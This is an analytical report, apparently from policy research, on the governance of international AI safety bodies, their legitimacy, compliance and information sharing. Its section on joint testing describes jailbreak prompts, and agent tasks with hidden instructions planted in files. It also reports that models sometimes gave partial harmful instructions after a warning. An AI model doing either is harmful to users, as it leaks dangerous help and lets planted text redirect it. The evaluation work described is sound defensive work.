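Unlike the summits, the Hiroshima process has a regular way to follow up on its code of conduct. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own reports on how they apply the code, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but reporting is voluntary and nobody is required to verify them.

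### Do non-binding texts achieve anything?

Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers consider such efforts insufficient, because they rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles while developers face less oversight than other high-risk industries. They instead propose a treaty that would let a network of safety institutes pause the development of a dangerous model, a power that no summit text grants.

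The strongest defence of non-binding texts is that they create institutions and shared terms on which governments can later build binding rules. The record on institutions is fairly good. The UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore founded safety institutes between Bletchley and Seoul, and the EU set up an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. The Network and the International AI Safety Report also came out of the summits. Some of these governments would probably have acted anyway. The UK launched its institute at Bletchley, so the declaration can't have caused it. But ministers want to have something to announce by the time of a summit, and China's association of safety institutions, launched alongside the Paris summit, fits this pattern.

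Shared terms have lasted less well at the summits. Governments agreed on a description of "frontier" AI at Bletchley and on examples of severe risk in Seoul. Neither "frontier" nor "severe" appears in the Paris text, and hosts dropped "safety" from the summits' names after the first one.

Terms from non-binding texts have had more effect in law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system much as the OECD's voluntary principles do. Safety frameworks may also be entering law. Stelling and colleagues found that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements, so companies may have to disclose documents that they first published voluntarily.

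The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose thresholds before the Paris summit. If they had, legislators would have had an agreed figure to write into law, or at least to debate.

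## Does inclusion earn legitimacy and compliance?

The summit texts are not binding, so they only have an effect if governments and companies choose to follow them. Supporters of wide membership think governments are more willing to follow rules they helped make. They assume that inclusion makes a body fairer, that people and governments then see it as more legitimate, and that this legitimacy leads them to comply. Any of these assumptions can fail. A body might become fairer without anyone noticing, or governments might see it as legitimate and still break its rules.

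### What gives a body the right to make rules

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines ruling as issuing rules and penalising those who break them or rewarding those who keep them. An institution has a right to rule only if people have a moral reason to comply that doesn't depend on the merits of each rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason, even if one of the rules seems pointless. A certification club with import bans would rule in this sense, but the Network only gives advice.

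Buchanan and Keohane reject the common view that an institution gets its right to rule from the consent of states. Many governments violate the basic rights of their own citizens, so they lack the legitimacy their consent is supposed to confer. If every state had to consent, a tyranny could deny legitimacy to any institution, however useful. They also argue that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating those institutions, in answer to the claim that requiring consent protects the weak from the strong. If they are right, WAICO's 38 signatures and the UN's 193 members do not in themselves show that either body has a right to rule, and small countries may gain more from rules that restrain the United States and China than from an equal vote in a body that restrains neither.

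The consent of democracies that respect rights counts for more than that of other states. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution without such consent is illegitimate, but they do not think this consent is enough to make it legitimate. A weak democracy has to belong to the WTO to trade effectively, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would freely choose. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

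Their own standard also requires that an institution not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits, and no feasible alternative should be able to provide them much better. Its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals. Because outsiders can rarely check these things directly, the institution must also give them information and reasons, and let them challenge even its goals. The more of these conditions an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

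Buchanan and Keohane's standards for legitimacy do not include participation by everyone affected. A body of ten that published its reasons and answered its critics could have a better claim to legitimacy than a body of 193 that did neither. On this view, the Network's failure to publish its rules on admission and decisions is a more serious fault than its size. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. A testing body has to keep dangerous methods secret, but it could still publish how it chose its tests and respond to criticism of them.

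In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that people tend to judge AI governance by its outcomes and overlook its procedures. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties it would need to be legitimate. This standard seems too demanding for a body that only gives advice, and giving seats to undemocratic governments would not meet it.

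### A seat without staff

States with equal formal rights can still have very little influence. The WTO works by consensus, yet Richard Steinberg's study of the trade talks of 1986–94, which Buchanan and Keohane cite, found that poor countries' consent to the new rules was merely nominal, because their alternatives were so unattractive. Diana Panke's *Dwarfs in international negotiations* (2012) describes how small states often have too few staff and experts to prepare a position on every item, so they have to concentrate on a few.

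Suppose an AI body has five working groups, and each circulates a 60-page technical draft every month. The UK's institute could give each draft to a specialist. A ministry with one official for AI, telecommunications and data protection might read only one of the five. That official can still vote on all of them, but will probably follow a neighbouring country, a donor or the chair on the four they haven't read. Paying for the official's flight to Geneva would not give them time to read the other drafts.

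A shared regional institute could read the drafts for several such governments. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest adapting a practice from national administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and takes account of them. A country outside the body could then object to a draft before the members adopted it. A non-member with good advisers might change more of the text than a member whose official had not read the draft, although writing a useful comment also takes expertise.

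### What citizens say about an equal say

The best evidence on whether fairer procedures improve a body's standing comes from survey experiments. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an institution and compare their answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, any differences probably result from the descriptions.

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Each treatment group of about 820 people read a short favourable statement about an international body, for example that it holds its meetings in public. Respondents then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a statement. The questions covered the UN's work on military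 conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| What the statement was about | Average rise in confidence (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

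All six statements raised confidence by a statistically significant amount, so procedures and results both matter to the public. But an equal say, the quality closest to what supporters of universal membership promise, had the smallest effect. It had no significant effect on confidence in any of the three bodies taken separately, partly because splitting the sample makes small effects harder to detect. Openness and efficiency, which a small body can offer, raised confidence more.

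Dellmuth and colleagues think the experiment understates real effects, since respondents read one sentence once. They also chose favourable statements, knowing that people react more strongly to bad news. Learning that their country had no seat might therefore lower citizens' confidence more than the equal-say statement raised respondents' confidence. The experiment did not test that, and it did not test wider membership either, because a body can give its existing members an equal say without admitting anyone new.

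Confidence is also an imperfect measure of legitimacy, because a person can trust a body to do its job well and still deny that it has any right to give orders.

The climate results are another reason for caution, because none of the statements had a significant effect there. *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, a post from Stockholm University, suggests that existing beliefs and cultural conflicts probably determine what people think of climate bodies, while procedures and results may matter more for the IMF because its aims are more contested. Redesigning an AI body may do little for its reputation if opinion on AI hardens as opinion on climate has, but its procedures may matter more if people still disagree mainly about what it should do.

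Another survey experiment, with 1,600 people in each of Germany and the United States, tested whether giving a climate body more power would reduce public support for it. On average it did not, even when the body could decide by majority vote and countries would apply its decisions automatically. Respondents understood that this meant less national control. The result is encouraging for large bodies that want to stop requiring consensus, although ministers may want to keep their veto even if voters would not mind losing it.

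There is less evidence about the people who negotiate treaties and instruct regulators than about ordinary citizens. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 members of elites in several countries and sectors between 2017 and 2019. Those who were satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an international body was tended to regard it as more legitimate. That fits the experimental results, but it can't show which came first, because an official who already likes the IMF may also rate its procedures more generously.

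### Whether fair procedures make states comply

In 2021, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk described a hypothetical body to 978 officials from 35 international organisations, varying four of its features at random (*How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, 2024). The officials rated how far they expected member states to comply, from −2 (no compliance) to 2 (full compliance), with "don't know" counted as 0.

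| Change in the imaginary body | Change in expected compliance |
|---|---|
| Economic sanctions instead of naming and shaming | 0.170 |
| All members can take part in decisions, instead of a powerful few dominating | 0.145 |
| Inspections and other sources of information, instead of states' own reports alone | 0.076 (unclear) |
| Outside experts working with staff, instead of staff alone | 0.060 (unclear) |

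This is the most direct support for the claim that inclusion earns compliance. Officials expected fair decision-making to help about as much as economic sanctions, with no meaningful difference between the two estimates. But both effects are modest. The margin of error for fair decision-making runs from almost zero to about 0.28 on a four-point scale, and all four features together explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers.

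The officials were also predicting what states would do, not reporting what any state had done. Tokhi and colleagues invited about 12,000 people, and only 8.4 per cent took part. International officials may overrate fair procedures because running them is part of their job. Every state in the description was already a member, so the experiment compared a body that a few members dominate with one in which all can take part. It did not cover states outside the body. A government that used the result to argue for admitting fifty more members would have to assume that they would all get a real part in decisions.

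Almost 80 per cent of officials from financial bodies thought that states would comply or fully comply, while 45 per cent of those from security bodies expected states to barely comply or not comply at all. A limit on frontier models is probably more like a security issue than a financial one, because governments may see these models as a source of military power.

Including people from outside government may also help. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, argues that monitoring by the International Labour Organization deepens compliance when third parties can take part, because they supply information that lets the organisation check what states report about themselves. The AI equivalent might be a channel for a developer's engineers or outside testers to report that a required test never took place, which government representatives would rarely know.

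### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, is hard to reconcile with the view that compliance depends on inclusion. The G7 created it in 1989. It has about forty members, yet about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Most of these jurisdictions have no seat of their own and take part through one of nine regional bodies.

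Teams of assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work. If a country does not fix serious weaknesses in time, the FATF can put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a blacklist. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but a bank in Frankfurt will check customers from a listed country more carefully, or drop them, because it fears penalties from its own regulator.

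In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had found a milder effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), with listed countries receiving up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sending as many as before. The two estimates measure different things, and in both the effect of listing is hard to isolate because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

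Governments respond to the pressure of being listed. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing made a country significantly more likely to criminalise the financing of terrorism. By the FATF's count in 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but the FATF also acknowledged that many countries still had trouble making these laws work. A parliament can pass a law in a month to get its country off a list, but prosecutors then have to bring difficult cases for years, and fear of being listed may not be enough to make them do it.

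Jurisdictions on the FATF's lists have complained about who draws them up. The first list, in 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, none of them members, including the Bahamas, Dominica and Nauru. Pakistan, a non-member that was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, accused India, a member, of using the FATF for political ends. The accusation became hard to dismiss in 2021, when India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told party colleagues that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list.

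Membership does not guarantee protection from grey-listing, since the FATF has also grey-listed Turkey and South Africa, both members. A country's size seems to help more. In its 2016 assessment, the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership but did not list it.

So governments will adopt rules they had no part in writing if the penalty for refusing is severe enough. This seriously weakens the claim that compliance requires inclusion, but it does not make inclusion worthless. The FATF kept adding large economies. Russia, which was on the 2000 list, became a member in 2003, China joined in 2007 and India in 2010. In 2024 the FATF also changed its listing criteria to reduce pressure on the least developed countries. Its members evidently thought that leverage alone was not enough, or that some states were too big to leave out.

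Buchanan and Keohane give a reason they may have been right. Support that rests on self-interest or fear can disappear when circumstances change, but moral commitment may last. If banks found a way to do business without the main financial centres, a country that had obeyed only because of the list would have little reason to continue.

### Leverage over frontier AI

An AI body could copy the FATF's method if companies had similar reasons to avoid listed countries. Suppose forty governments listed countries whose data centres rent out advanced chips without checking who the customers are. Chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers might then avoid those countries. If they did, Malaysia, which wants data centres and depends on foreign chips, would have a strong incentive to tighten its checks, whether or not it had a seat on the body.

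The threat of being listed, like a certification club's trade bans, would be much less effective against the leading producers. American companies supply much of what a listed country would lose access to, and China already faces export controls, so it would lose less from a listing than a country with full access would.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese companies contributed to their report, so it is not a neutral source on this point. But even if controls work better than the report suggests, the United States already imposes them, so threatening China with them would give it little reason to comply. The United States could instead offer to relax some controls if China accepted outside tests, though no government has publicly proposed this.

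The FATF also had ten years between its first recommendations, in 1990, and its first list, and by then governments had agreed on what a sound law looked like. An AI body would need a comparable standard before any bank, insurer or cloud company could act on its list. Without one, a listing would look like a political decision, and companies outside the listing governments' reach might ignore it.

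Leverage could therefore get many host countries and customers to comply without giving them a vote. The leading producers would have to agree, and they would probably do so only if they had some part in writing the rules. Inclusion improves compliance most among the states that a club finds hardest to coerce, which are not the ones with the strongest claim to a say on grounds of fairness.

### When outsiders build their own body

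A state that dislikes an institution can also turn to another one. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how dissatisfied coalitions challenge existing institutions by moving an issue to a friendlier forum or by founding a new one, which they call *competitive regime creation*. If exclusion leads states to found a new institution, a small group could face a rival with different rules and many more members.

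Past cases suggest that states create rival institutions more because they are dissatisfied with existing ones than because they are excluded from them. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, although all three belonged to the older International Energy Agency. China was a member of the World Bank when it proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. These governments had seats but could not get the existing body to do what they wanted. Admitting a state to an AI safety body may therefore not satisfy it if the body's agenda stays the same.

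Guey and colleagues apply Morse and Keohane's idea to WAICO, which they see as well placed to compete with Western groups. They also consider it as a complement to the UN, but they think a third reading fits best, in which WAICO is "a caucus with an address" that helps developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums. Such a caucus would compete for influence over the UN's rules but would not need rules of its own.

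The timing partly supports the view that excluding China led to WAICO. China proposed the organisation eight months after the Network met without it. But Xi had presented the initiative that WAICO grew out of earlier, two weeks before China attended the Bletchley Park summit. China was already promoting sovereignty and development while it was still part of the main Western-led forum on AI safety.

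Exclusion explains the other signatories even less well, since a few already belonged to GPAI or the Network. Membership of the Network would not have given Togo a data centre. Guey and colleagues expected any lack of overlap with GPAI to reflect governments' own choices.

China would therefore probably have founded something like WAICO even if it had been invited to San Francisco. But an invitation might have let Chinese and Western institutes begin comparing testing methods before either side had an organisation to defend. If WAICO's work on technical standards produces tests that conflict with the Network's, developers may have to choose between them or pay for both. That would be the clearest sign of a rival regime in Morse and Keohane's sense, and a real disadvantage of having kept China out.

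## Who may take part in testing models and writing standards

Chinese and Western institutes could compare their testing methods without showing each other any unreleased models. A state that can safely take part in comparing methods or in testing unreleased models may not be suited to the other task. An institute needs Kiswahili speakers to test whether a model refuses harmful requests in Kiswahili, but to test a model before its release, it needs a developer willing to hand the model over and computers that are very hard to break into.

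### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, their experts met weekly and used three benchmarks, or standard sets of questions for scoring models, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but the institutes wanted to practise testing together rather than learn anything new about Llama.

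The institutes found that small differences in method can change the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. For example, the same model may get different scores if one institute lets it write out its reasoning and another asks only for the answer. Institutes have to agree on such details before they can rely on one another's results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues' *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which records what each member did in all three exercises, reports that the model also did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

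Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise. They published a summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in Paris in February 2025. The UK led a part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger part, which tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

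The institutes used 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules (*jailbreaking*), and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of the prompts across nine languages. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its judgments.

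Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, though results stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. They failed most often against jailbreaking. In Kiswahili, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automated judge could detect the warning and miss the instructions, so the exercise needed human readers. The institutes ran most tests only once and had few reviewers for each language, so these findings are only indicative.

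In July 2025 nine members tested *AI agents*, which are models that can use tools such as email to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. The UK again led the cybersecurity part, and Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part in detail. It used 158 tasks in nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay.

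Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others required the agent to read a file containing a hidden harmful instruction, or left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should get an email. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction or asked the user for clarification. All the tools were simulated, so a failure could not hurt anyone.

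Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report that the models' judgements differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and were usually least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one model claimed support only for English, which may partly explain this. The Network has no Indian member. Its institutes found people who knew Hindi and Telugu, but an Indian institute could supply more reviewers and would know more about the frauds common in India. For this kind of work, adding India would probably help more than adding a fourth European member.

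### Who ran the models

The table shows the number of exercises in which each member led a part, ran models itself, or designed something new, such as tasks or scoring methods. The counts come from Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, who treat leading a part as a form of design.

| Member | Led | Ran models | Designed something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
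| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model. Canada translated and analysed the Cantonese and Farsi tests, and Kenya did the same for Kiswahili. Kenya also wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks for the agent exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own testing platform and supplied the guides for scoring them.

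Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that an institute in this position takes part without becoming able to test models on its own. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the testing, including its scoring. They acknowledge that the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work, and that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles.

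A lack of computers or staff may explain Kenya's role in the Network. Kenya has a full seat, so a lower status cannot explain it, and Kenya could have downloaded both models in the language exercise, so secrecy cannot explain it there. If Kenya did lack resources, paying for computing time would help it more than any change in the membership rules. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues doubt that resources alone would be enough while other institutes decide which harms to test for and how to score the answers. Their concern about scoring is reasonable, because the automated judges did badly in Kiswahili and the people best placed to notice had little control over the judges.

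Australia's part in the exercises is an argument against strict entry rules. In late 2024 it had not said whether it would set up a safety institute. Yet it ran its own Mandarin tests in the language exercise, with researchers from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A rule that admitted only countries with an institute could have excluded a government that did more of the testing than most members.

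### Agreement on methods

In December 2025 the members met companies and researchers in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. Two months later they published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. According to these points, evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should also check their results for errors, say how uncertain the results are, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. The other points concern realistic test conditions, separate reports on each evaluation, and findings that non-specialists can understand.

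Writing such advice requires no access to secrets, so members would risk little by letting outsiders help. Politics could still make it hard to include China. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Chinese institutes can use the published advice, but they are unlikely to be welcome at meetings that the United States attends partly for that purpose.

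The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on, and three members published papers on these questions around the time of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore wrote about testing a whole AI system, including the software around the model. France advised institutes with few resources to start with cheap tests and to ask which results would change a decision. According to AISI, Canada argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work but withhold test questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing such questions could help attackers, and a model that had seen them in training would get a misleadingly good score.

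Canada could write usefully about openness even though it had run no models in the joint exercises. Members with different skills can contribute to work on methods, and so can people outside government, since companies and civil society groups also attended the Seoul meeting. The members plan to write further guidance, particularly on testing agents.

### Why few institutes see unreleased models

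Institutes can test a released model without its developer's permission, but they usually need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. In their 2024 plan for the Network, Adan and colleagues explain that developers may prefer to deal with institutes one by one because the members' powers over companies vary a great deal. For example, a developer might voluntarily show a model to the British institute but hesitate if the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on such models, would also see the results.

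The risk of leaks is another reason to limit access, since some members may protect their computers less well than the American and British institutes do. Test results can be sensitive too. If testers discover that a model can break into the software that controls power stations, their government may want to fix that software before telling nine other governments.

Wider access would let more institutes look for dangers before release and let developers follow one set of procedures instead of several. But each new institute would probably add less than the last. A tenth would mostly repeat the others' work, yet it could leak as much as any of them. An institute that can test something the others can't is an exception. For example, a safeguard may work in English but fail in Kiswahili, and the institutes with access may have nobody who would notice.

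The Network could deal with part of this problem by sharing tests instead of the model. Kenya could send its Kiswahili tasks to the British institute, which would run them on the unreleased model and return the scores. Singapore did much the same with Kenya's fraud tasks. Kenya would still depend on another government to run the tests properly, which is the arrangement that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues criticise. But Kenya could report a failure while the developer still had time to fix it.

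### What the UK and US institutes should share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the two institutes closest to the leading developers could decide what to tell the Network. Sharing can help members agree on risks, trust one another and avoid duplicating work. Once information seems useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it contains company secrets or other sensitive material, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful systems or misuse them.

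If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network, though they might still give it to a close ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. The table shows where Thurnherr places the main kinds of information.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network for now |
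|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research on safety and testing | Access to unreleased models |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Detailed test methods | Results of tests on unreleased models |
| Testing software | Test results, once the model is out | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of abilities and risks | Reports of cyberattacks on developers |

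Test results move from the last column to the middle one when the developer releases the model. After release, the results reveal less to competitors, and other governments need them more because people in their countries may be using the model. A rule that classified results only as secret or public would not account for this change. The Network could instead agree that members will normally receive results within, say, 30 days of release, unless the results explain how to cause serious harm.

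A weakness of Thurnherr's method is that benefits only determine whether a piece of information is worth considering. After that only the risks count, so even a very large benefit can't outweigh a definite risk. Suppose thieves copy an unreleased model from an American company. A full report would show how they got in, so the institutes would withhold it, even though other governments urgently need to know that criminals may have the model. Thurnherr accepts that the institutes could perhaps share less detailed reports. A short warning that described the model's dangerous abilities, but not the weakness in the company's defences, would meet most of that need.

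The proposal is also based on British and American interests. It includes the trust that sharing could earn from other countries, but gives no separate weight to the harm their people might suffer if information were withheld. A body in which those countries had votes might set different limits on sharing. Thurnherr expects the limits to change anyway, for example if the two institutes gain legal power to demand information from companies and so need to worry less about losing the companies' cooperation.

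Sharing methods could do some harm even if nothing leaked. Thurnherr warns that if every institute adopted the same methods, they might all make the same mistakes. Members therefore have a reason to keep some tests of their own and compare results, even if developers would find a single test more convenient.

A large group of countries might at first have few incident reports to share. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 report examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed some arrangements. Countries without a reporting system could still receive warnings, and probably need them more than others do.

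### The ISO/IEC committee

Standards are usually voluntary, but they can become binding if a law refers to them. The best-established source of international AI standards is JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations that bring together national standards bodies. Each country can have only one body representing it in ISO.

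The committee has *participating members*, which vote and must take part in the work, and *observing members*, which can comment on drafts but do not vote in the committee. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observing members, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief. Every country that then had a safety institute was a participating member, but the EU, which has a similar office, was not. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia were also active, so the committee had a far wider reach than the Network.

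By that date the committee had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. These included standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but most standards work dealt with AI in general rather than frontier AI. The committee normally revises a standard only every five years. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so a small ministry may have to pay to read standards that its country's companies follow.

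Experts draft the standards in working groups, so a list of members does not show who writes them. These experts are supposed to give technical advice, not defend their countries' interests. Most national standards bodies lack deep knowledge of AI, so they rely on people and companies in their own countries to tell them what position to take. Safety institutes could help by advising their national bodies or having staff nominated to the working groups.

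Opening a forum to every country does not solve these problems. The ITU, the UN's communications agency, also wants a larger role in AI standards. Critics say its procedures are weak and let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

### Three groups for writing standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories. The third, and widest, is the ISO/IEC committee. The brief rates each group on responsiveness (keeping up with the technology), legitimacy and expertise.

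| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The legitimacy ratings do not quite fit the reasons given for them. The brief rates the Seoul signatories low, although it argues only that their exclusivity might reduce their legitimacy slightly. It rates the group with China higher, even though that group would probably meet in private and leave out companies, civil society and most developing countries. It could also have only two members, the United States and China, instead of eleven. The higher rating makes sense if legitimacy depends mainly on agreement between the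 leading producers, or if the other signatories also take part. But the brief suggests leaving those signatories out to keep the talks quick, so it seems to rate one version of the group for legitimacy and another for responsiveness.

The ISO/IEC committee's low ratings are due more to its habits than to its size. It can revise a standard at any time, so its members could shorten the five-year cycle without excluding anyone. The countries with safety institutes already belong, so they could also raise the committee's expertise just by sending people from those institutes.

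The suggestion that the Seoul signatories set safety thresholds is also open to question. A threshold sets how much danger is acceptable, and some of that danger would fall on people outside the group, so thresholds are a poor fit for the group with the lowest legitimacy. Thurnherr regards them as a political choice that each jurisdiction may want to make for itself, and Adan and colleagues would keep the question of acceptable risk out of the Network. The signatories are better suited to agreeing on how to measure a danger, which depends more on expertise.

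The brief's example of a subject for the ISO/IEC committee is also odd. It is *interpretability*, which means understanding how a model reaches its answers. The committee has the least expertise of the groups, and NIST has listed interpretability among the subjects that need more basic research before anyone can write standards. The brief may have confused it with *interoperability*, the ability of different systems to work together, since its explanation is about systems that work across borders. Interoperability suits a wide committee because a common interface is more useful when more countries adopt it.

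Governments can work through more than one of these groups. For example, the Seoul signatories could draft a way of measuring resistance to jailbreaks and submit it to the ISO/IEC committee. Most institutes would first need a wider mandate and more staff, although CAISI already has the job of helping industry develop voluntary standards. The committee would also need a real chance to change the draft before companies started using it. Otherwise, most countries could only endorse the finished text, as happened with the G7's code of conduct.

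### Companies and civil society

Developers know their own models better than anyone else, and testers who lack that knowledge may fail to bring out a dangerous ability. Companies could help develop common tests, classify abilities that matter for safety, and decide how to document models, as Adan and colleagues suggest. But companies also have reason to prefer tests that their products pass, and they could shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as *industry capture*.

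A body could limit companies to observer status, invite them only to certain meetings, or ask for their views through formal consultations. Written comments are easier to trace than informal conversations, especially if the body publishes them with its replies. The risk of capture is greater in ISO and IEC, where industry leads much of the work and national bodies may depend on companies for advice. A government that keeps companies out of the Network's decisions could still end up voting for their preferred text in the standards committee.

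It is hard to tell how much companies have influenced the Network. They took part in the San Diego discussions, and the eight points published afterwards include no requests for developers to act, such as by giving evaluators better access. That does not prove capture, because the discussions were about how to run and report tests. The companies' influence would be easier to judge if the Network published what each one proposed.

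Researchers outside government can bring skills that the institutes lack. AfroBench, a project of the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages, while the Network's later exercises covered only one, Kiswahili. But such groups may depend on the companies whose models they test. Uhura, another Masakhane project, described by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI gave the team free credits to use its models, and several team members worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but the companies could have ended its access at any time. If the Network wants independent researchers to take part, it may have to pay for their computing time.

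### The widest safe circle for each task

These limits are for peacetime conditions and would need review if, for example, a member suffered a serious leak. "Everyone" includes Chinese institutions.

| Task | Widest safe circle | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test methods | Everyone, including companies and independent researchers | Speakers of each language check the tests |
| Dangerous test methods | Institutes with strong security and a need for the details | Others receive summaries |
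| Test results | The testing institute and the developer before release; all Network members afterwards | Withhold results that explain how to cause serious harm |
| Access to unreleased models | The few institutes that have the developer's consent or a legal right to access | Other institutes can send tests for them to run |
| Standards | All national standards bodies | A smaller group may write the first draft, but the others must be able to change it |
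| Incident reports | Every government for warnings; those that can help fix the problem for technical details | Leave out company secrets and unrepaired weaknesses from warnings |
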